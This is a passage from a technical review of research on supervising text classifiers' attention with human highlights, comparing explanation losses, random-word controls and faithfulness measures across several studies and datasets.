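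Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, graded explanations by how much they improved a model's accuracy. They compared a model trained with explanations to one trained without, testing both on new texts that came without explanations. For human highlights, they used the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues collected. Training BERT's attention on the highlights raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 reviews, and from 81.1% to 84.0% with 1,200. Training the model to predict the highlights as an extra output helped much less, with accuracies of 75.2% and 82.5%.

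Pruthi and colleagues then deleted a growing share of the highlights at random. Accuracy fell as that share grew, with a correlation of −0.72. This suggests the highlights helped training, although deleting them also reduces the amount of guidance. The result does not show which words the trained model relies on.

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, focused on data from new sources. They trained BigBird, a transformer that can read long texts, on short film reviews or on e-SNLI. They combined three ways of scoring words with six ways of comparing the scores with human marks. None of the 18 combinations significantly improved results on data from the training source. Many did better on data from other sources, and the largest gains came with attention for reviews and with input × gradient for e-SNLI's sentence pairs. Input × gradient multiplies the numbers that represent a word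 by the gradient of the output with respect to them.

The table gives accuracy in every row but the last, which gives F1. For reviews, Joshi and colleagues' results come from training attention with mean absolute error. For sentence pairs, the table shows the best of the 18 combinations.

| Study | Training data | Test data | Labels only | With human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacey and colleagues | SNLI | SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 |
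| Stacey and colleagues | SNLI | SNLI pairs that a classifier gets wrong from the hypothesis alone | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| Stacey and colleagues | SNLI | MultiNLI | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| Stacey and colleagues | SNLI | Pairs designed to expose crude rules about sentence structure | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| Stacey and colleagues | SNLI | Pairs that people wrote to be difficult for models | 31.81 | 31.41 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 600 film reviews | Film reviews | 75.5 | 81.5 |
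| Joshi and colleagues | Short film reviews | Short film reviews | 94.22 | 93.89 |
| Joshi and colleagues | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | 89.83 | 96.17 |
| Joshi and colleagues | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews | 92.07 | 94.75 |
| Joshi and colleagues | e-SNLI | MultiNLI | 46.15 | 55.26 |

The gain of 6.3 points on long film reviews is uncertain. Joshi and colleagues trained each model three times, and the accuracy of the models trained without human marks had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs, so a single bad run could account for much of the difference.

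Some of their other results are hard to explain if the classifier was learning people's reasons for each label. In one experiment, they replaced the human marks on each review with marks on every word from a general list of sentiment words. With input × gradient, accuracy on long film reviews was 95.8% using the list and 95.5% using the individual marks. With attention, it was 94.3% using the list and 96.2% using the individual marks. Knowing which words mattered in a particular review therefore added little or nothing to accuracy.

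In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled reviews and estimated how many highlights or new labels annotators could add in a given time. Thirty minutes of highlighting helped about as much, on average, as 24 hours of labelling new reviews. In 30 minutes, the annotators could highlight only 16 reviews, which provides very few examples of what people look for.

They also tested the classifiers on IMDb film reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, which comes closer to measuring reliance than testing on ordinary reviews does. Training attention raised accuracy from 85.1% to 89.4% on the edited reviews and from 88.4% to 91.5% on the originals. Because the classifiers improved on both sets, the slightly larger gain on the edited reviews is only weak evidence that they shifted specifically towards the words that people changed.

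### The same training with more measurements

Ferreira and colleagues repeated the sentiment experiment with a BigBird model and the same short film reviews, but trained each version 15 times. They used three guided attributions, one at a time: top-layer attention, attention rollout and input × gradient. Top-layer attention is local, and the other two are global.

They used two further methods, ALTI and DecompX, only for checking, because these take too much time or memory to run at every training step. Both split the output of each layer into contributions from individual words and follow those contributions through the network. ALTI covers only the attention part of each layer, while DecompX covers every part. One version of DecompX also includes the final step that turns the marker's numbers into a label.

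With the ordinary joint loss and top-layer attention as the guided attribution, average F1 on long film reviews rose from 91.0 to 93.1, about a third of the gain Joshi and colleagues measured. The standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 2.4, largely because fewer runs went badly. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a main benefit of the explanation loss is that training less often produces a model that generalises poorly. Even with 15 runs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so the 2.1-point gain could still be due to chance. The gain on Yelp reviews was smaller, from 94.4 to 95.1, but more than twice its standard error.

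The table shows agreement with the human marks on held-out short film reviews. The score is AUC multiplied by 100, so chance is 50.

| Guided attribution | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
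| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

Without an explanation loss, top-layer attention agreed with the human marks less than chance. Stacey and colleagues found a reason in BERT, whose attention often went to full stops and common words such as "a" and "is". Training top-layer attention with the loss raised its agreement from 35.6 to 78.6. But DecompX, which follows information through the whole network, gave 58.5 before training and 58.4 after when the final step was included, so by that measure the classifier relied on the marked words no more than before.

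ALTI is an exception, rising from 59.0 to 64.5. Part of this rise may come from the top layer itself, since ALTI's calculation includes that layer's attention. But the rise is too large to dismiss, so reliance on the highlighted words may have changed slightly.

Ferreira and colleagues also compared how classifiers trained with and without guided attention rank words. Even two classifiers trained on labels alone rank words somewhat differently, because each run starts from different random numbers. Under the explanation methods that were not guided, a guided classifier differed from one trained on labels alone about as much as two classifiers trained on labels alone differed from each other. Guided training increased agreement only at the top of the network.

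### How attention can match without the label depending on it

By the top layer, the position of a marked word can contain information from unmarked words. A small example shows how this lets a model match the human marks without relying on the marked words.

Take "I hate this movie?", where a person has marked "hate" but the classifier has learned that a question mark means a negative review. Suppose that the network has two layers:

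1. In the lower layer, the position of "hate" attends to the question mark and adds what it finds there to its own numbers. It now contains information about both.
2. In the top layer, the start marker puts all its attention on the position of "hate" and receives both pieces of information.
3. The classifier uses only the information about the question mark and labels the review negative.

The top-layer attention matches the target exactly, with 1 on "hate" and 0 everywhere else, so the explanation loss is zero. Yet replacing "hate" with "love" would leave the predicted label unchanged, while replacing the question mark with an exclamation mark could reverse it.

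Attention rollout would detect this. It averages each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, because a position also keeps its own earlier information, and then multiplies the results through the layers:

$$R = \tilde A_2\,\tilde A_1, \qquad \tilde A_l = \tfrac12 A_l + \tfrac12 I$$

We can write the positions in the order start marker, "hate", question mark, and leave out the other words because they get no weight. Assume that the marker and the question mark attend only to themselves in the lower layer. The marker's row of R is then

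$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0.5&0.5\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.25 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

Rollout gives "hate" and the question mark equal shares, so a loss on rollout would penalise this network. The network could lower that loss by having the position of "hate" attend to itself in the lower layer. The rollout row would then be (0.5, 0.5, 0), and information from the question mark could no longer reach the classifier by this route.

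The gradients differ in the same way. Let h^l stand for the numbers in layer l and a_l for the rollout scores up to that layer. Each set of scores depends on the one below it, a_l = ρ(h^l, h^{l−1}; a_{l−1}), where ρ is the rule that combines them. The gradient with respect to the parameters θ therefore includes the term

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial a_{l-1}}\,\frac{\partial a_{l-1}}{\partial \theta}$$

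which repeats in every layer down to the first. This term directly adjusts how the lower layers distribute their attention. A loss on top-layer attention lacks it. Such a loss can still change the lower layers, because their output determines the attention at the top, but it does not penalise them for mixing in unmarked words.

Rollout can also miss an influential token, because it counts attention weights and ignores what they transmit. If the position of "hate" gave the question mark a weight of only 0.1 in the lower layer, rollout would give the question mark a share of 0.025, although later layers could amplify that small signal enough to determine the label. ALTI and DecompX account for the size of the transmitted numbers, so they are better suited to checking the result.

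Ferreira and colleagues describe this as the model hiding its use of unmarked words in the lower layers. But a pretrained transformer already mixes words in its lower layers, so the network may not have to move anything there. Redirecting the top-layer attention may therefore remove little of the information it was using. The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, coming from the non-guided scores and the layer-by-layer comparison. Ferreira and colleagues did not trace a particular unmarked word through a trained network or swap words to see what happened.

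### Forcing agreement through the whole network

Guiding a global measure instead of local attention had little effect in joint training. Agreement with the human marks rose only from 27.9 to 28.7 with rollout and from 50.7 to 53.8 with input × gradient. A global measure should work better if models can too easily match local attention to the marks.

Ferreira and colleagues also trained the network on the explanation loss alone, to test how closely it could match the human marks. With rollout, the loss on held-out reviews reached 0.032, compared with 0.064 in joint training, and agreement reached 89.4. The network could therefore match the marks much more closely than it did in joint training. One reason for the gap is that the researchers chose λ and the other settings by how well the model classified.

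They also raised λ in steps from 0 to 100. As the explanation loss fell, the classification loss rose, and the trade-off was steeper for rollout than for top-layer attention. If matching the marks had helped the model classify, the losses should have fallen together over at least part of the range.

Ferreira and colleagues then turned the explanation loss into a requirement:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b$$

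The bound b is close to the lowest explanation loss the network can reach. In practice, training minimises the classification loss plus μ(L_expl − b) and increases μ while the explanation loss is above the bound. With a fixed λ, training can end with a high explanation loss if that lowers the classification loss enough. Here μ keeps growing until that trade no longer lowers the total loss. Ferreira and colleagues also rejected any saved model whose explanation loss on held-out reviews was more than 10% above the bound.

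| Constrained attribution | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

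Constraining top-layer attention brought its agreement with the human marks to 87.6 but left the DecompX score unchanged. Constraining rollout raised every score, including DecompX from 57.5 to 81.3. Because these scores come from several methods that work in different ways, the network very probably came to rely more on the marked words.

These scores have to be read together with accuracy. The model that Ferreira and colleagues trained on the rollout loss alone had a DecompX score of 83.3, although it had never learned to classify reviews. High agreement shows that most of the information reaching the marker comes from marked words, but the model may still use that information badly. The table gives average F1.

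| Training | Short film reviews (same source) | Long film reviews | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.36 | 91.01 | 91.20 | 94.41 | 83.89 |
| Joint, attention | 94.33 | 93.10 | 91.87 | 95.09 | 84.10 |
| Constrained, attention | 94.45 | 90.59 | 90.65 | 94.52 | 83.38 |
| Constrained, rollout | 91.11 | 89.56 | 89.19 | 92.40 | 81.44 |
| Constrained, input × gradient | 91.59 | 75.80 | 83.35 | 88.99 | 79.95 |

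The rollout constraint lowered F1 on all five test sets. The drop of 1.5 points on long film reviews is within the variation between runs, but the drops of 2.0 to 3.3 points on the other four are at least four times their standard errors. Input × gradient did worse on the new sources, partly because its training was unstable. Only about one run in three reduced both losses.

Constraining top-layer attention had almost no effect on F1 for short film reviews, as we would expect if the classifier kept using the same information. On Yelp reviews, F1 was 94.5, down from 95.1 with joint training, even though top-layer attention agreed more closely with the human marks (76.0, up from 69.7, on 50 reviews that Ferreira and colleagues annotated). This also suggests that the gain did not come from matching the marks, but the evidence is weak because the drop in F1 is small compared with the variation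 between runs. Long film reviews do not help settle the question, because the constraint lowered both F1 and agreement there.

The shift towards marked words was also weaker on new data. On the 50 annotated Yelp reviews, the rollout constraint raised the DecompX score from 60.3 to 67.9, a gain of 7.6 points compared with 23.8 on short film reviews. The classifier had partly learned which words people mark in one source and did not fully apply this to another.

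Ferreira and colleagues also looked for a link between agreement and F1 across individual runs. Models that agreed more with people, whether on short film reviews or on the new sources, did not have higher F1 on the new sources. F1 on short film reviews was no better as a predictor, so researchers cannot easily use either measure to pick out in advance a model that generalises well.

### What the drop in accuracy can and cannot tell us

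Ferreira and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the link between explanation supervision and reliance on marked words, and that greater reliance does not seem to cause the gains on new data. They have strong evidence for the first conclusion when the guided attribution is top-layer attention. The second is plausible but less certain, because the constrained models differ from ordinary ones in other ways besides their reliance on marked words.

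For attention and rollout, the targets give every marked word in a review the same share of the weight. If a person marks "truly dreadful", the constraint requires as much weight on "truly" as on "dreadful". Joshi and colleagues point out that the marked words are unlikely to be equally important, and that a loss which penalises every deviation may make a model overconfident about them. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from forcing equal shares rather than from relying on the marked words. Fixing only the marked words' total share would help to separate these two causes.

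The marks may also be incomplete or wrong. For the short film reviews, a simple procedure derived the marked words from annotators' sentiment ratings of phrases. No one had asked the annotators which words justified the label of the whole review. For the 50 Yelp reviews, a language model proposed the marks and the researchers corrected them.

Unmarked words can matter for the label. In "The cast is charming, but I left early", a person might mark only "left early". The word "but" shows which half of the sentence counts, and a classifier that gives it no weight loses that information. Kamp and colleagues found signs of this in a collection of hateful and offensive posts, each marked by several annotators. Their models mostly learned more from all the words marked by any annotator than from only those marked by every annotator, so words that some annotators left unmarked were useful too.

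Kamp and colleagues also measured how much a classifier's confidence in the correct label fell when they removed all the unmarked words. In most of their comparisons, the classifiers were right more often on texts where this drop was large. They take this as evidence that the unmarked words affect predictions, often by interacting with the marked ones. However, part of the link comes from the measure itself, because confidence in the correct label can drop a lot only if it was high before, and the classifier is more likely to be right on texts where it was high.

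The attribution methods are another source of doubt. Pruthi and colleagues compared the top 10% of words that seven methods selected for a sentiment classifier. The overlap between any two methods ranged from 11% to 49%, and random selection would give 10%. Ferreira and colleagues tested their six methods by keeping or removing the highest-scoring words, and ALTI and DecompX performed best. They ran this test on the classifier trained on labels alone, so the results support the choice of methods but are not direct evidence about the constrained classifiers. A more direct test would be to replace marked words with their opposites and count how often each classifier changes its label.

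All these results come from one task and one pretrained model. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, because their questions concern the training method itself. This is reasonable for the mechanism, since every transformer mixes information between words before its top layer, but less so for the effect on accuracy, which varies a great deal. When Kamp and colleagues trained the last-layer attention of four models on 14 versions of six tasks, average results improved in about half of the combinations: six versions each for BERT and GPT-Neo, seven for Pythia and eight for ModernBERT.

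Results on familiar and new data differed most in the task of recognising arguments in text. Training BERT's attention raised its F1 by 14% on topics absent from the training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. None of the other three models benefited on new topics. That the gain depended so heavily on the pretrained model suggests that models were not simply learning a better way to recognise arguments from the human marks. However, Kamp and colleagues ran each setup only three times and mostly kept the default training settings.

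The experiments of Stacey and colleagues are the most likely exception to the pattern Ferreira and colleagues found. They used about 550,000 sentence pairs, compared with Ferreira and colleagues' 6,920 reviews, and their training also shifted attention towards the premise in the layer below the one they trained. Comparing two sentences may also leave a classifier with less freedom than judging the tone of one. But Stacey and colleagues measured only attention, so their results could mean either that the classifier relied more on the marked words or that the loss changed little outside the last layers.

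### Changing what the classifier reads

Researchers still present attention training as a way to get faithful explanations. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses the squared error between attention and human marks as its explanation loss, and describes the resulting explanations as both plausible and faithful. A close match with the marks supports only the claim that they are plausible.

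A different design makes the explanation part of the decision. In *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023), one network selects a fixed percentage of the words and a second predicts the label from them. Training adds three losses to the label loss. One rewards selecting the words that people marked. The other two reward selections that score well on measures like ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so these two losses depend on how the classifier behaves when words are removed.

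Ghasemi Madani and Minervini's results show that plausibility and faithfulness can differ widely even in this design. On a scale from 0 to 1, training on human marks without the two removal losses gave a plausibility of 0.94 and a faithfulness of 0.72. Training with the removal losses but no human marks gave 0.36 and 0.92, and using everything gave 0.99 and 0.88. They also report better accuracy on data from new sources.

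Like the explain-then-predict models, this design still allows some shortcuts, because the first network reads the whole text and could signal the label through which words it highlights. Pruthi and colleagues give the example of highlighting the first word for one label and the second word for the other. A loss that rewards agreement with human marks makes such a code harder to use, but the network could still work out the label first and then choose among several plausible words to signal it.

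Research on images supports the distinction between training a model's attributions and changing its inputs. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* found that attribution losses mainly made explanations more plausible, while using the marked regions to alter the training images changed the model's behaviour more directly. According to the paper, attribution losses can also work when the marks identify what determines the label.

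*Where Not to Learn* (2026) is a partial counterexample. It trains image classifiers with a loss on attributions, and agreement with the object outlines improved even under attribution methods not used in training. Two control classifiers used the same outlines only to alter the training images, which did not fully account for the overall gain in accuracy. An attribution loss can therefore have effects beyond the measure it trains, but the paper does not treat the improved agreement as proof that decisions depend on the outlined objects.

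## Random words compared with human highlights

If human highlights improve a classifier because of the words they mark, training on other words should not help. Stacey and colleagues ran a similar test with their shuffled targets, but on only one task and with a very large training set. Herrewijnen and colleagues ran the random-explanation control on three tasks, with training sets as small as 100 texts. Random words often helped as much as human highlights, as random regions had in the early work on questions about images. However, human highlights usually did better than random words when the training data contained a strong spurious feature.

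### Four ways to train attention

Herrewijnen and colleagues trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later transformer of similar design, in four ways. One used only the labels. Another also trained the top-layer attention, averaged over all heads, to match human highlights. A third did the same with equally many random unmarked words. The fourth, a method from *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022), spreads attention evenly over the whole text by rewarding high entropy:

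$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$$

where a_i is the attention to word i. In a four-word text, H is 1.39 when each word gets a quarter of the attention and 0.17 when one word gets 97% and the others 1% each.

*Training Classifiers on Human Explanations* compares five losses for both human-highlighted and random words. Suppose BERT gives the words of "I hate this movie" attention of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and only "hate" is marked. Mean absolute error, mean squared error and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measure how far these numbers are from a softmax target. Attention mass adds up the attention on unmarked words and divides by the length of the text, which gives (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.2. Order loss penalises the model when an unmarked word gets more attention than a marked one, as "this" and "movie" do here.

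On long texts, the softmax target requires only a small shift in attention. It gives each marked token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) e, or about 2.7, times the weight of an unmarked one. The long film reviews average 489 tokens, of which people marked 33, so the marked tokens' combined target is 33e / (33e + 456), or about 16% of the attention, compared with 7% if attention were even. The attention-mass loss, however, keeps falling until the marked tokens get all the attention.

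Herrewijnen and colleagues trained classifiers to judge the sentiment of film reviews, detect hate speech, and decide whether a comment supports or opposes a topic. For sentiment, they used the long reviews for which Zaidan and colleagues had gathered highlights and a set of short reviews. They trained on 100, 200 or 500 texts or on the full training set, with three runs each, and also tested on data from other sources. They used an automatic search of 20 trials to choose the learning rate and λ that gave the best classification on validation data.

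### Similar gains from human and random words

The table shows BERT's average F1 on unseen reviews from the training source. The last two columns average the results of the five losses.

| Training reviews | Labels only | Even attention | Human highlights | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 long | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 200 long | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 500 long | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
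| All 1,472 long | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 100 short | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 200 short | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 500 short | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All 6,541 short | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The large gains came when training on 200 or 500 long reviews or on 200 short ones, and random words produced most or all of these gains. Human highlights did better in most rows, but usually by only one or two points. Results on new sources were similar. With 500 long reviews and the KL loss, F1 on Yelp reviews rose from 0.53 to 0.80 with human highlights and to 0.78 with random words. With all the long reviews, F1 was already 0.79 without attention training.

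Some of the gain over labels alone probably comes from the hyperparameter search. With 200 short reviews, the labels-only classifier had an F1 of 0.37, close to the 0.33 from giving every review the same label, so it had barely learned the task. The search gave it a learning rate of 0.0001, a thousand times higher than the one selected for 100 reviews. The comparison between human and random words is more reliable because both seem to have used the same settings, since the paper lists only one learning rate and one λ for each loss.

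Hate speech is an exception to the general result. With 500 training posts, DeBERTa's F1 was 0.39 with labels only. Under four of the five losses, human highlights raised it to 0.69–0.71 and random words to 0.45–0.64. The random-word runs also varied much more. With all 14,102 posts the difference disappeared, and even attention matched both, at 0.74. BERT's printed results for hate speech on familiar data duplicate those for short film reviews, so they can't confirm this. The stance results are weak evidence because the test set had only 21 comments.

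### Attention changed more than SHAP

Herrewijnen and colleagues used SHAP to check whether the classifiers now relied more on the marked words. They used AUC to measure how well the SHAP values agreed with the marks on 100 test texts from each dataset, except for stance, where they used all 21.

The short reviews are the clearest test. After training on all of them, BERT's attention had an AUC of 0.49 with labels only and between 0.74 and 0.83 with human highlights. The SHAP score was 0.64 with labels only and between 0.60 and 0.62 with human highlights, about the same as with random words. Closer attention to the marked words did not mean that the rest of the network relied on them more, as Ferreira and colleagues had found with other attribution methods.

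The long reviews are less informative because the attention hardly changed on them. The attention's AUC was 0.64 with labels only and between 0.63 and 0.70 with human highlights, so SHAP had little change to detect.

SHAP scores rose when attention training improved classification. With 200 short reviews, for example, BERT's SHAP score rose from 0.54 to about 0.6 whether its attention was trained on human highlights or random words, except under the KL loss, where training failed. A classifier has to use some of the sentiment words to judge sentiment well, and people tend to mark those words. Better classification can therefore lead to higher agreement with people, even when the training targets contained none of the words people marked.

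### Attention training as noise

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that attention training adds noise, which makes overfitting harder. To test this, they shuffled the training labels so that a text's words no longer predicted its label. A classifier could then lower its training loss only by memorising individual texts.

Without attention training, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With attention training, neither model converged in the period shown, and the loss curves for human and random words were very similar. This is good evidence that an attention loss can slow memorisation whichever words it directs attention to. It is weaker evidence that slower memorisation caused the gains in the main experiments, where differences in learning rate could also have affected how quickly the models overfitted.

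The idea that noise can regularise a network is much older. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved that adding small random noise to a network's inputs has the same effect as adding a penalty on its slope. Take a network with one input x, output y(x) and target t, and let the error be ½(y − t)². On each pass through the data, add a new random number ξ to x, with mean zero and variance η². If the noise is small, the average error is approximately

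$$\tfrac12(y-t)^2 + \tfrac12\eta^2\,(y')^2 + \tfrac12\eta^2\,(y-t)\,y''$$

where y′ is the slope of the output and y″ its curvature. The best output at each x is the average of the targets there. At that output, positive and negative values of y − t cancel, so the last term averages to zero. This leaves the ordinary error plus a penalty on the squared slope.

For the linear model y = wx, the slope is w and the penalty is ½η²w², which is weight decay. With many inputs, the penalty sums the squared slopes for all of them, much as the gradient penalty of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez would if someone marked every feature as irrelevant. Cross-entropy gives a similar result, except that Bishop's formula divides the squared slope by y(1 − y). This multiplies the penalty by 4 at a predicted probability of 0.5 and by about 11 at 0.9, so the same slope gets a larger penalty when the network is confident.

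Bishop's theorem applies to attention training only by analogy. Bishop adds new noise to the inputs on every pass, whereas Herrewijnen and colleagues leave the text unchanged and apparently choose the random words once for each text. Unlike input noise, noise in the targets produces no slope penalty in Bishop's analysis, because the network learns the targets' average. Human highlights are also not random. An attention loss may still hinder memorisation by pulling the parameters in directions unrelated to the labels, but Bishop's proof does not cover that case.

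### Reviews with altered punctuation

In another experiment, Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a spurious feature in 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 long film reviews. In positive reviews, they replaced every full stop and question mark with an exclamation mark. In negative reviews, they replaced every full stop and exclamation mark with a question mark, so "I hate this movie." became "I hate this movie?" They tested the classifiers on reviews altered in the same way, on reviews with the punctuation reversed, and on unaltered reviews.

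The random targets also excluded exclamation and question marks. Random words therefore directed attention away from punctuation, as human highlights did, so any advantage of human highlights must come from something else.

Each pair in the table lists F1 with human highlights first and with random words second. The percentages are the proportions of training reviews that had altered punctuation.

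| Attention loss | BERT, 25%, reversed | BERT, 75%, unaltered | DeBERTa, 25%, reversed | DeBERTa, 75%, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Even attention | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Attention mass | 0.23 / 0.11 | 0.64 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
| KL divergence | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.82 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.06 / 0.06 |
| Absolute error | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.78 / 0.43 | 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.20 |
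| Squared error | 0.27 / 0.09 | 0.83 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.06 / 0.06 |
| Order loss | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.45 / 0.31 |

For BERT, human highlights beat random words in both columns under four of the five losses. Under the fifth, order loss, the two worked equally well. The difference is clearest with squared error. With 75% of the training reviews altered, F1 on unaltered reviews was 0.55 with labels only, 0.57 with random words and 0.83 with human highlights. Random words did not lower F1 here, so the advantage of human highlights comes from which words they mark.

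But BERT still relied heavily on punctuation. An F1 of 0.27 on reversed reviews is well below the roughly 0.5 that guessing would give. With 75% of the reviews altered, the best F1 on reversed reviews was only 0.01, though the same classifiers reached 0.83 on unaltered ones. Training on human highlights seems to have taught BERT more about sentiment without making it ignore the punctuation. If punctuation moved the logit by 6 and the sentiment words moved it by 3, the classifier would be right when the punctuation was uninformative and wrong when it indicated the opposite sentiment, because 3 − 6 = −3. If the words moved the logit by only 0.2, the classifier would do poorly on unaltered reviews too.

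A stronger explanation loss reduced this reliance. When half the training reviews were altered and the targets were human highlights, raising λ improved F1 on reversed reviews. As with the gradient penalty, the λ with the best ordinary accuracy may not be the one that reduces this reliance most.

DeBERTa relied less on the punctuation to begin with, and its results are less clear. Human highlights did best with absolute error, scoring 0.73 against 0.52, but the standard deviations were 0.24 and 0.34, so three runs are too few to establish a difference. Order loss gave DeBERTa its best F1 on reversed reviews at 75%, but its F1 on unaltered reviews fell from 0.88 to 0.69 with human highlights and to 0.73 with random words.

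Some of the printed numbers also look wrong. For DeBERTa with squared error, every average score is the same for human and random words, including an attention AUC of 0.62. Under the other losses, random words gave attention AUCs between 0.48 and 0.50. For human highlights, the standard deviations under each loss are identical at all three levels of alteration, which is very unlikely for separate experiments. BERT's results go in the same direction under most losses, but the paper gives no reliable measure of how much they would vary.

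### A change in behaviour that SHAP did not show

Training on human highlights changed how BERT classified the reviews but barely changed its SHAP scores. With 75% of the reviews altered, the score was 0.54 when BERT was trained on labels only, and averaged 0.54 with human highlights and 0.52 with random words. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that attention training changes the decision process only slightly, that SHAP misses subtle changes, or both.

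The choice of score may explain much of this. AUC measures how often a marked token ranks above an unmarked one, and an average long review has 456 unmarked tokens. If 20 of them are exclamation or question marks that a classifier ranks above everything else, and it stops using them so that they fall to the bottom, the AUC rises by only 20/456, or about 0.04. The standard deviations of the SHAP scores were between 0.01 and 0.04, so even a change this complete could go unnoticed.

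Adding up the SHAP values of the punctuation marks would be a more direct test. It would also show whether BERT relied less on punctuation or had only learned to also use the sentiment words. The F1 scores on reversed reviews suggest mostly the latter.

### Do more sufficient highlights make better targets?

If the content of highlights matters, some should make better training targets than others. Kamp and colleagues expected the best targets to be highlights with good sufficiency scores. The score is near zero when the highlighted words alone are enough for the correct label, and negative when the rest of the text makes the classifier less confident. In one short film review, their classifier was more confident of the positive label when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the full text.

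Across six tasks, sufficiency did not reliably predict how much attention training helped. For BERT, the rank correlation was −0.49, which is in the expected direction but could easily be chance with so few tasks (p = 0.33). The other three models showed weak correlations or none. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well a network could learn to predict which words people had marked.

One comparison did favour the paper's hypothesis. In the hateful and offensive posts, the words marked by at least one annotator were more sufficient than those marked by every annotator, and they mostly made better targets. ModernBERT improved by 22% with the larger set and by 14% with the smaller one. However, the larger set also covers more of each post, so sufficiency may not be the reason.

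ModernBERT's gain also fits the pattern in the experiments with random words, where attention training helped most when training on labels had gone badly. Its F1 was 0.50 without highlights, and the 22% gain brought it to about 0.61, still below the 0.66 that BERT reached from labels alone. Kamp and colleagues did not train on random words, so their results don't show whether the gain came from the content of the highlights or from regularisation.

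The researchers made one check of whether training had taught BERT and Pythia to decide from the marked words. If it had, removing everything else should have changed the models' confidence less than before. Instead, the average change was larger or more variable.

### Plausible attention without human highlights

In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) tried to make attention look more like human highlights, not to improve accuracy. They used recurrent networks with a single attention layer on e-SNLI, hate speech and restaurant reviews. Early tests on models like BERT had suggested they were unlikely to find a layer or head with plausible attention.

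They compared three extra losses. The first rewards agreement with human highlights. The second rewards low entropy, which concentrates attention on a few words, the opposite of the even-attention condition above. The third uses targets from a simple rule that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives, which make up 73% of the words people marked in e-SNLI.

All three could make attention more plausible, though the rule had little effect on hate speech. On restaurant reviews, the rule sometimes produced more plausible attention than the human highlights did, but there it used some human information, weighting each word by how often people had marked it. The entropy loss used no human information, so attention can come to resemble human highlights even without training on human explanations.

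More plausible attention did not make the networks more accurate. Training on human highlights left F1 about the same on hate speech and restaurant reviews and lowered it on e-SNLI, possibly because the annotators' instructions led them to leave out useful words. A strong entropy loss also lowered F1 on e-SNLI, from 0.815 to about 0.793. For one pair of sentences about children on a rug, this loss left attention only on "with" in the premise and "rug" in the hypothesis.

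Adding recurrent layers below the attention layer improved classification but made attention less plausible under all three losses. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the extra layers discard information that the attention layer needs to tell words apart. They did not test whether any of the networks relied on the words that received attention.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* includes such a test for BERT. Compared with an earlier BERT trained only on labels, attention training raised a score for overlap with human highlights from 0.130 to 0.539, while F1 barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.682. Faithfulness scores for the words with the most attention also changed little, with comprehensiveness worsening from 0.447 to 0.417 and sufficiency improving from 0.057 to −0.013.

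In one example, a hateful post compares refugees to rabid foxes. After training, the model's attention shifted to the words people had marked, and the probability it assigned to "hate speech" rose from 7% to 39%. The highlights may have influenced the model's decision, but it still wrongly labelled the post "offensive", with a probability of 60%.
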